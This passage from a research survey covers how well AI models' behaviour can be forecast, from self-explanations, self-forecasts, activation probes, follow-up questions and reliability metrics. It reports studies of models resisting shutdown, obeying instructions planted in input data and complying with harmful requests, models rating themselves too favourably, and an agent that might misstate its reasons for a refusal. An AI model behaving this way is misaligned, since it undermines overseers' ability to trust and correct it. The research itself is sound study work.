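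Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, with an average NSG of 0.06 compared with 0.43 for diabetes diagnoses. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

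### Comparing the target with an informed outsider

To test whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than other plausible explanations do, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations helped more in all five families, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. The researchers attribute this to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that is available to it but not to an outside observer.

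The advantage of the targets' own explanations over substitutes was consistent but small. It was largest for the GPT-5 family, where NSG was 0.36 with the targets' own explanations and 0.32 with substitutes, so substitutes gave nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. At the hit rates in this study, the difference amounts to about one percentage point. Since the substitutes never came from the target's family, the comparison doesn't show whether a near-identical model could have explained the target just as well.

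Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for privileged self-knowledge by training two models on the same records of one target, as Binder and colleagues had done. Claude Opus 4.6 collected the records by searching replies to mostly real user prompts for unexpected behavior, then editing the prompts and sampling new replies to find the cause.

In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each experiment became a yes/no question about whether a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers left out borderline cases, where the change was between 15 and 50 points.

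They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained a separate copy of each on the same number of questions about the other model. Neither model was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. All four trained versions approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on the target.

This conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models on questions about hints planted in prompts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviors are varied. They haven't tested the second idea with a larger dataset.

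Untrained models were poor at judging what had influenced them. In one test, a user asked whether the author of an online post had behaved badly and added an opinion. The researchers then asked the target whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, but Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no".

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the simulatability test on their own data. Explanations from untrained targets did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the targets to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

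### Asking a model about its tendencies

An explanation concerns one decision, but the finance office may want to know how often the agent will break a rule across many offers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to forecast such rates for their own behavior. It used nine behavioral tests and nine models from six developers, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

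One test measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back. The model forecasts this rate for each exam subject, and its score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. A score of 0 means the forecasts don't track which subjects have high rates.

| Information given | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Someone else, about the model |
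|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | not tested with all models |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | not tested with all models |

Better information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself added nothing measurable. With the exact questions, the average of the other models' self-forecasts correlated with the target's behavior at 0.35, better than the target's own forecast. The best method in the study averaged the other models' measured rates, without consulting the target, and reached 0.53.

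Claude Sonnet 4 might have done better with the records only because it was better at reading them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's.

Asking a model about itself introduced a bias. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the test predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. On a test of tool misuse under pressure, direct questions produced the same denial for every situation. So the finance office shouldn't be much reassured if the purchasing agent says it would never exceed the price ceiling.

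The average of other models can't help predict a target where it behaves unusually. In one test, the model plays an airline service agent, and a customer keeps pressing it to break the airline's policy. Nearly all of the reliable variation in this behavior was specific to each model, and the average of other models had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's behavior. Self-knowledge would help most here, but the self-predictions of models shown the test material reached a correlation of only 0.11. This is weak evidence, because the test had only seven situations per model and the forecasts used only the opening state of each conversation.

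Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the smaller models on the four tests that didn't involve agents. The larger models' forecasts from a description scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Given the exact questions, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The larger models' forecasts fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the larger models' own.

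Reasoning gave a similar result. With the exact questions, it improved self-forecasts by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek, and slightly worsened them for Claude. Forecasts about AI agents in general improved more, by 0.26 and 0.28, so the models seem to have become better at working out what an AI agent would do. The experiment used only a low reasoning setting.

### Why the results differ

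The studies gave models different tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked for explanations of decisions about records with a few features, where one sentence can name the deciding feature. Karvonen and colleagues selected behavior because it was unexpected, and many of their cases were mistakes. A model that doesn't recognize its mistake is unlikely to explain it correctly. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. They suggest that a model's activations can contain information about its next reply, but that no single run contains a rate across situations.

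A training experiment in their paper fits this suggestion. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 questions about properties of its own next reply. Its hit rate on new questions of this kind rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

The predictors in Mayne's study initially saw only the target's yes/no answer, so an explanation could add a lot. In Karvonen's study, the predictors saw the target's whole reply, which may already have contained much of what an explanation would add. Blandfort and Pawar compared self-forecasts with forecasts about AI agents in general. Most of what a target says about itself seems to be general knowledge, which is consistent with Mayne's finding that other models' explanations provide most of the gain.

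Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models as released, while Karvonen and colleagues compared forecasts from models trained on thousands of examples. Training might teach another model to predict the target as well as the target predicts itself, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

**Access to reasoning.** Some of the targets' advantage in Mayne's study may come from having access to their own reasoning, which the substitute explainers lacked. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, the only family that doesn't reason before answering, but still above zero. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests without reasoning.

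A predictor that can read a model's reasoning needs an explanation less. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with visible reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast the effects of edits with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning, though the two sets of questions differed. Reasoning can also mislead a predictor. When the researchers asked Qwen to choose two shows from a list and write a story, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 replies.

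### Which statements a predictor can use

The target's explanations of particular decisions are its most useful statements about itself, especially for predicting how it will respond to a slightly different case. The predictor should still test them on a few known decisions, because some explanations are badly misleading.

The supplier might gain more from an explanation than these studies suggest. The predictors in the studies saw the target's whole prompt, but the supplier doesn't know the hospital's instructions. An explanation that the hospital requires delivery within fourteen days would help the supplier with every later offer, even if the agent had no special knowledge of itself and merely repeated its instructions.

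Records of the target's behavior are better evidence of its broad tendencies than its self-predictions are. Without records, a predictor can measure similar models or ask the target how AI agents in general would behave, which avoids much of the target's bias toward flattering itself.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have privileged self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the most direct evidence that they have some. The researcher inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This shows that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but noticing an inserted concept is a very different task from forecasting a purchasing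 decision.

A target may also have a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether their results hold for models that have one. For example, the hospital may have told its agent not to reveal the price ceiling. If the agent blames the delivery date for a refusal that was really about price, the supplier will improve the wrong term of its offer.

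## Forecasts from internal activations and mid-run signals

A predictor with access to the target model's weights can read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model runs. A probe is a small classifier or regression that turns these numbers into a forecast. It needs only one pass over the prompt, while ten reruns would take 100,000 tokens, so the hospital's finance office could forecast the purchasing agent's decision before the agent generated any text.

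### How to build a probe

A language model keeps a list of numbers, often thousands, for each token it reads. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to its values. A probe usually reads it at one layer and one token. The steps for the purchasing agent are as follows.

1. Give the agent a set of old offers, each with its full instructions. Save the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, because only there can the activations reflect the entire prompt. Do this for several layers.
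2. Run the agent ten times on each offer at its usual temperature. The share of runs in which it accepts is the label.
3. For each layer, fit a linear model that forecasts the label from the saved numbers.
4. Pick the layer that forecasts best on offers left out of step 3. Then test the probe on further offers, including kinds of product that never appeared in training.

The usual model in step 3 is a logistic regression:

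p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the saved list, w·h is the sum of its numbers after each is multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b to minimize the log score.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simpler method to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly. They averaged h over the questions the model got right (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference as the weights:

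w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)·w / ‖w‖

The last term, ‖w‖, is the length of w. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) on successes and (1, 1) on failures. Then w is (2, 0), and a new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the side of success. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. The score isn't a probability, and converting it to one requires calibration on past records.

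A linear probe can't do much reasoning of its own, so if it forecasts well, the information was probably already in the activations in a simple form.

### Forecasting success before the answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question. The researchers added a small extra output to the model and read the estimate from it at the question's last token. They also tried training models to state their confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

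*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) used a different label, semantic entropy, which normally takes many samples per question to compute. The researchers sorted training questions into high and low entropy and fitted a logistic regression to the model's activations, so a new question needs only one pass. They also tested a version that uses the activations at the token just before the answer. These labels require no answer key, and they help predict how noisy the target will be on a prompt, but not which answer it will give.

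Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well forecasts of correctness carry over to new subjects. For six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other kinds of question. For comparison, they also trained assessors on embeddings of the same trivia questions and asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

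| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| The country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School math word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but the probe transferred much better to most other subjects. There were some exceptions to these averages. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

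No method trained on trivia predicted success on the math word problems. The researchers suggest that factual and mathematical correctness lie along different directions in the activations. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on every dataset, which supports this explanation. The activations apparently contain some information about success on math problems, but a probe can't learn to find it from trivia.

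Probes trained on the smaller datasets also had nearly unrelated weights in most cases, which suggests that some learned cues specific to their subject. For example, a probe for city questions might detect how famous the city is. A probe trained on glove offers therefore needs testing on laboratory equipment before the hospital relies on it there.

A robust probe needed only about 160 trivia questions for training, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Probes on middle layers did about as well as probes on any later layer, while probes on early layers did poorly.

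### What activations add to the text

A probe is worth using only if it beats a predictor that reads the same text without access to the weights. Whether it does depends heavily on the predictor chosen for comparison. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone, a weak baseline, gave 0.66.

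*HARISSA* (2026) includes a stronger baseline, a classifier trained on the text of the question. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning puzzles but only 0.53 on medical questions. The wording of a puzzle shows how hard it is, whereas success on a medical question depends on whether the model knows the fact. Activations can reflect that knowledge, so a probe has the most to add on questions like the medical ones.

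*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to forecast whether its answer would be correct. On 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. However, a language model fine-tuned to make the forecast from the visible text did about as well. The probe's lead over the simple features is also uncertain, since only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

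The purchasing agent's offers are short emails, and most of what makes an offer borderline is visible in the text. The finance office should therefore try a text-only assessor first.

### Forecasting behavior during reasoning

Probes can forecast an agent's actions as well as correctness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict an agent's next moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time when it read the activations after the agent's reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best hit rate for the next five moves in a row was 7%, compared with 0.1% by chance. The activations therefore contained some information about the longer plan, but too little for a usable forecast.

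Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, forecast choices while a model was still reasoning. They studied four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviors:

- taking a small reward now over a larger one later
- choosing personal wealth
- resisting shutdown
- complying with a harmful request
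- obeying an instruction planted in the input data
- siding with a user whom most people judged to be in the wrong

They first ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Depending on the model and behavior, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different choices across runs, so for those prompts something during the run settles the choice.

To find out when, they cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it at least ten more times from that point. They labeled each sentence with the share of continuations that ended in the behavior. In one example, a model was 70% likely to comply with a harmful request if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% likely if it began "Alright, so I need to". Even with thirty continuations from each opening, the standard error of this difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller.

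The probe forecast the label from the residual stream at the end of each sentence, at a middle or later layer of the model. The researchers trained and tested it on separate sets of 100 prompts. Its forecasts were off by 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the first three behaviors, which are multiple-choice questions, and typically by 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. For every model and behavior, the probe beat both random forecasts and always forecasting the average rate.

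Part of the error comes from the labels. If the model is equally likely to produce either outcome, the share measured from ten continuations differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to have an error of that size.

The researchers also measured how often the forecast and the label fell on the same side of 50%. This hit rate ranged from 64% to 91% and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. Some of these rates are less impressive than they look because a constant forecast could also score well. In ordinary runs, gpt-oss-20b chose personal wealth only 8% of the time, so always forecasting that it wouldn't would be right about nine times in ten. The comparison of average errors is better evidence that the probe works.

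### Features that foretell and features that detect

A probe can detect a behavior that has already happened without being able to forecast it. Kortukov and colleagues call the patterns behind these two abilities detection features and prediction features. They trained a second probe, identical to the first except that its training data contained only activations from the final answers, where the behavior was already in the text. They tested both probes on the reasoning that came before those answers.

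The detection probe was clearly worse at forecasting every behavior, but the gap shrank in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared on the final answers. A filter that the finance office trained on finished acceptance emails could therefore spot acceptances very well and still be little help in predicting what the agent will decide.

The researchers conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently, but there is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap. Final answers differ from reasoning in style and position, so a probe trained only on answers would probably do worse on reasoning even if the underlying features were the same.

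The steering experiment shows that the forecasts distinguish between different continuations of one run. The study's baselines don't establish this, because a probe could score well just by recognizing which prompts tend to produce a behavior. In the experiment, the researchers had each model write ten candidates for its next sentence, all following the same prompt and earlier text. They scored the candidates with a slightly stronger, nonlinear probe and kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast. This lowered one model's rate of taking the small immediate reward from 46% to 5%, or raised it to 89%.

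These labels are expensive. A run of 10,000 tokens might contain 400 sentences, so ten responses per offer and ten continuations per sentence would make 40,000 continuations, each half a run long on average. At the purchasing agent's price of $0.20 a run, that would be about $4,000 per offer, so the finance office would have to limit its labeling to a few points in each run.

### Follow-up questions for closed models

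When the weights are out of reach, a predictor can ask the model questions instead. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer a question and then asked it about 50 yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" The feature for each is the probability of "yes":

z(j) = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up j)

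A linear model then uses these features to predict whether the answer was right. The method assumes only that the replies differ between right and wrong answers, not that they are true. The features also include the language model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options.

For GPT-4o-mini, the method had an AUROC of 0.73 on math word problems and 0.79 on programming contests, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for semantic entropy. On open-ended questions, the method often beat probes that read the activations of open models.

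The follow-up method also transferred well between datasets. When the researchers trained a predictor for Llama 3 70B on one of two question-answering datasets and tested it on the other, it scored 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.49 and 0.50, no better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado's probes did transfer well between factual subjects, so this probe's failure may be partly due to the datasets or to how the researchers built it. In the second direction, the model's confidence in its own answer scored 0.78 by itself, so the 50 questions don't account for all of the follow-up method's performance.

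If the developer doesn't release token probabilities, a predictor can instead use the share of "yes" replies when the model is asked each follow-up question several times. This lowered AUROC by less than two points in a test on GPT-3.5. The error from sampling grows with √n/k, where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of samples per question, so a larger training set needs more samples per question.

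The same features can reveal changes to the target. They distinguished GPT models with ordinary system prompts from copies prompted to answer wrongly, with hit rates of 87% and 93%, and from copies prompted to hide bugs in code, with hit rates of 99% and 100%. They also often distinguished models of different sizes. A predictor with old records of a target could use such a test to detect that someone has replaced the model or its instructions.

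This method is reactive because the questions come after the answer, so the finance office could use it only if the agent's software holds the order back. The supplier could at best use it on a rented copy, and would have to guess the instructions.

### Signals partway through a long task

A predictor gets new evidence as an agent works through many steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early that evidence becomes useful. Five open models researched difficult questions with a search engine, making up to 80 tool calls, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also computed several measures from token probabilities.

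The final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure had an AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining the measures didn't help. The models were also overconfident. Their average confidence at the midpoint was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues propose path switching as the explanation. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, and confidence in the abandoned line has little to do with the outcome. In one run, a model was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% at the first step and 55% at the fourth, just before it found the right person by combining the clues. On the hardest English-language question set, 87% of runs contained at least one switch. Confidence began to track correctness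 only after the last switch.

Agents that change files as they work can't start over as easily. On command-line tasks, stated confidence at the midpoint had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, and these agents switched paths less often. A purchasing agent that only reads and compares documents is more like the researchers' search agents, so its confidence halfway through may be a poor predictor of its decision.

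Activations seem to give earlier warning of failure than outward signs such as error messages and token probabilities. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated online shop. After each action, a logistic regression probe read the activations at the action's last token and forecast whether the episode would fail. In the first round, a scorer that used only outward signs was barely better than chance, while the probe already matched the best performance that scorer reached in any round. Stopping episodes that looked likely to fail saved up to 60% of generated tokens in the game and 55% in the shop, while aiming to keep 90% of the successful episodes.

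These savings don't show that the probe could distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same forecast.

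In the large collections of agent runs studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the usual AUROC compared different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each task scored up to 0.945. Within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts by the same model at the same task, was just 0.50 to 0.55 for early forecasts, including those from probes on activations. Forecasts improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. Stopping runs early saved resources only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

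Ruan and colleagues tested their probe on tasks absent from its training data, so it could not have memorized them, but it could still have detected which ones were hard. Stopping runs on hard tasks saves tokens, so the probe is still useful. The result is weaker evidence that activations early in a run predict how that particular run will end.

The relevant AUROC depends on when the forecast is needed. Before a run begins, the prompt is the only evidence, and a supplier choosing between two draft offers wants to know which one the agent accepts more often. Once the agent has started work on an offer, the finance office already knows roughly how likely the agent is to accept it and wants to know whether this run will end in acceptance.

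### Who can use these methods

| Method | Access needed | When the forecast arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | The weights, the full prompt and labeled past runs | Before the first token |
| Probe during the run | The same, plus the run as it happens | After any sentence or action |
| Follow-up questions | The right to continue the conversation, and labeled past answers | After the answer |
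| Stated confidence | The right to instruct the agent to report it | At any step, but most useful at the end |

If the hospital runs an open model on its own machines, its finance office can use all four. If it rents a closed model, only the developer can read the activations, so the office can use only the last two. The supplier has none of this access. It could build a probe on an open surrogate, but the probe would forecast the surrogate's choices rather than those of the hospital's model.

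Anyone who can build a probe can also rerun the target, and forecasts based on many reruns of the full prompt come close to the noise floor without any training. A probe therefore makes sense when an agent handles too many offers to run each one many times beforehand, or when the forecast is needed while the agent is still working.

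## Separating predictability from accuracy when comparing models

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models for its purchasing agent and wants the one whose mistakes it can foresee. It can't simply compare the Brier scores of forecasts about each model, because those scores depend heavily on how often the model succeeds. A model that always decides correctly and one that always decides wrongly can both be predicted perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.

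An assessor that always forecasts a model's task accuracy, c, has an expected Brier score of c(1 − c), where lower is better. This falls from 0.25 for a model that is right half the time to about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time, although the assessor can't tell in either case which tasks the model will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a benchmark that ranked models only by the quality of such forecasts would put a model that always fails in first place.

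Sometimes the less accurate model really is more predictable. In one example, System A is right on 66% of tasks and its assessor has a loss of 0.132, while System B is right on 50% and its assessor has a loss of 0.029. Always forecasting each system's average accuracy would give a loss of 0.22 for A and 0.25 for B, so A's assessor removes 41% of the baseline loss and B's removes 88%.

### Scores that allow for task accuracy

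The table compares two purchasing agents. The first, from the example in the definition of unpredictability, is right on 99% of offers with an exact delivery date and on half of those that say "about two weeks", which make up one in five offers. The second is right with probability 0.95 on every offer. The scores are those of an ideal assessor that knows these probabilities.

| | Trouble with vague dates | Random slips |
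|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 89% | 95% |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Winkler's score | 0.70 | 0 |
| Share of offers it can handle with at most 2% errors | 80% | 0% |
| Share of offers it can handle with at most 10% errors | 80% | 100% |

The raw Brier score favors the second agent, although nobody can foresee its mistakes.

**AUROC** corrects for a model's accuracy because a useless assessor scores 0.5 on average, however accurate the model is. It is undefined for a model that always succeeds or always fails, since there are no pairs of success and failure to compare, and it is very noisy close to those extremes. If a model fails once in 100 tasks, its AUROC is the share of the 99 successes with a higher forecast than that single failure. For a useless assessor, this share is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

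**Winkler's score** rescales the Brier score around the model's task accuracy c. For a forecast p, the score on one task is

[(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / β if the model succeeds

[c² − p²] / β if it fails

where β is c² if p is at or below c, and (1 − c)² if p is above it. The scores are averaged over all tasks. Like a skill score, the result is 0 for an assessor that always forecasts c and 1 for a perfect one.

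If the forecast p is the true probability of success, p lies some fraction of the way from the model's accuracy to 0 or 1, and the expected score is the square of that fraction. For a model with an accuracy of 0.9, a forecast of 0.95 is halfway to 1 and one of 0.45 is halfway to 0, so both have an expected score of 0.25. But if the model fails on a task with a forecast of 0.95, the assessor scores −9.25 on that task, so a few surprising failures can dominate the results of a small test of an accurate model.

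**The accuracy-rejection curve** plots a model's accuracy on the tasks a user keeps against the share rejected, with the lowest forecasts rejected first. Pacchiardi and colleagues define the predictably valid region as the largest share of tasks that a user can keep while holding errors below a chosen tolerance. The last two rows of the table give examples. At a 2% tolerance, the hospital can use the first agent if people handle the vague offers, but it can't use the second at all. At 10%, it can leave every offer to the second agent. The area under the curve summarizes accuracy across all rejection rates, and is 0.98 for the first agent and 0.95 for the second.

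These last measures deliberately depend on task accuracy. A perfect model has a predictably valid region of 100% with any assessor, and a model that always fails has a region of zero, even though both are perfectly predictable. The region therefore measures how much work the finance office can hand over. AUROC and Winkler's score are better for comparing how predictable two models are.

### Results for 41 models

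Pacchiardi and colleagues applied these scores to 38 open models and three versions of GPT-4o. They trained twelve assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning a question into numbers with three classifiers, for a total of 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors learned from results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and were tested on other MMLU-Pro questions. For the 38 open models, the researchers also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 tasks not used in training.

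On the familiar test, most pairs did about as well as a useless assessor, and some did slightly worse. Only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. An assessor would get a Winkler's score of 0.15 if its forecasts moved about 39% of the way from the average to certainty on every task. No way of representing the questions was consistently best.

The best pairs had large predictably valid regions when the user required 80% accuracy. This isn't surprising, since the strongest model, GPT-4o, got 75% of all questions right. The regions were much smaller at 90% and close to zero above 95%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, so the best pair may differ between users.

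Forecasts were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration, and the best pairs there were different from the best ones on MMLU-Pro.

When the study compared task accuracy with predictability, only accurate models had assessors with a high AUROC, though an accurate model could also have a poor assessor. The models formed two clusters, and within the stronger one AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose. For the weak models, no assessor got a Winkler's score above 0, and assessors with richer information about the question did worst, apparently because they memorized patterns that didn't hold on new questions. The researchers conclude that these models are inherently hard to predict. Guessing is a likely reason, since a weak model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions are often lucky.

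The strongest model's failures were different. For the best pair at the 80% requirement, the researchers listed the five wrong answers with the highest forecasts and the five right answers with the lowest. The unexpected failures were on short questions, many of which looked straightforward, while the unexpected successes were on very long questions, many about law or engineering.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) found that larger models with more training in following instructions could answer hard questions and still fail on easy ones in the same field. People's forecasts of the models' performance also became less reliable as the models became more capable. A user who assumes that a model can handle anything easier than the hardest question it has answered will therefore sometimes be wrong. The study predates reasoning models, so it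 doesn't show whether they have the same problem.

### Reliability metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues measure their four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the resources used, across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Task accuracy before and after tools fail, data formats change, or the user rephrases the request |
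| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its success, by calibration, AUROC and Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and each attempted every task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its own solution from 0 to 100, so the predictor in this study is the target itself.

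The paper describes the metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this isn't true of two of the most important ones.

Outcome consistency averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. For an agent with task accuracy c, the true value can't be lower than (2c − 1)². At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.81, while at 50% the score can be anything from 0 to 1. Of the two purchasing agents, the one with random slips scores 0.81 and the one that has trouble with vague dates scores 0.77, so the agent whose mistakes follow no pattern ranks higher.

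An appendix describes the metric as normalized by the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy c, but the formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy. Dividing by c(1 − c) would match the appendix's description. It would give 0 for the agent with random slips and 0.40 for the other, which are also the skill scores an ideal assessor would get.

The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence, so if an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its score equals its task accuracy. Something close to this happened on τ-bench, where all the agents were severely overconfident and most agents' confidence did not help identify the tasks they had solved. Predictability on τ-bench improved noticeably as models became more accurate, but part of this improvement probably just reflects the higher accuracy.

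AUROC is the most independent of accuracy among the twelve metrics. However, the printed formula gives no credit for ties, so an agent that reports 90 for every task scores 0 instead of 0.5.

The researchers accept the objection's point that a perfectly accurate agent would automatically be consistent and well calibrated, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. They also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time. The weaker claim that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability still holds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites the study for a similar claim, that capability measures alone can't establish whether a system will behave consistently.

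The findings differ by metric:

- Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.
- Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models.
- AUROC generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming better at recognizing their failures.
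- Most agents coped well with tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but they showed no significant gain in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. The consistency comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they ran on their providers' default settings, which may add randomness, while the other models ran at temperature 0.

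Faulty benchmarks can make an agent look unpredictable. Removing the τ-bench tasks with errors improved predictability for almost every agent. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence will look overconfident.

### The random share of a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is random. They split the error on a task into bias, the part that comes from the model's average behavior, and variance, the part that comes from differences between runs:

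error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all its errors come from variation between runs.

The measure is easiest to interpret when each outcome is simply a pass or a fail. If a task succeeds in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). This gives

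error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

which is the chance that a task that failed in one run would succeed in another. It is 0.54 for the purchasing agent that has trouble with vague dates and 0.95 for the one with random slips. With more than two possible answers, the measure also rises when a model picks different wrong answers in different runs.

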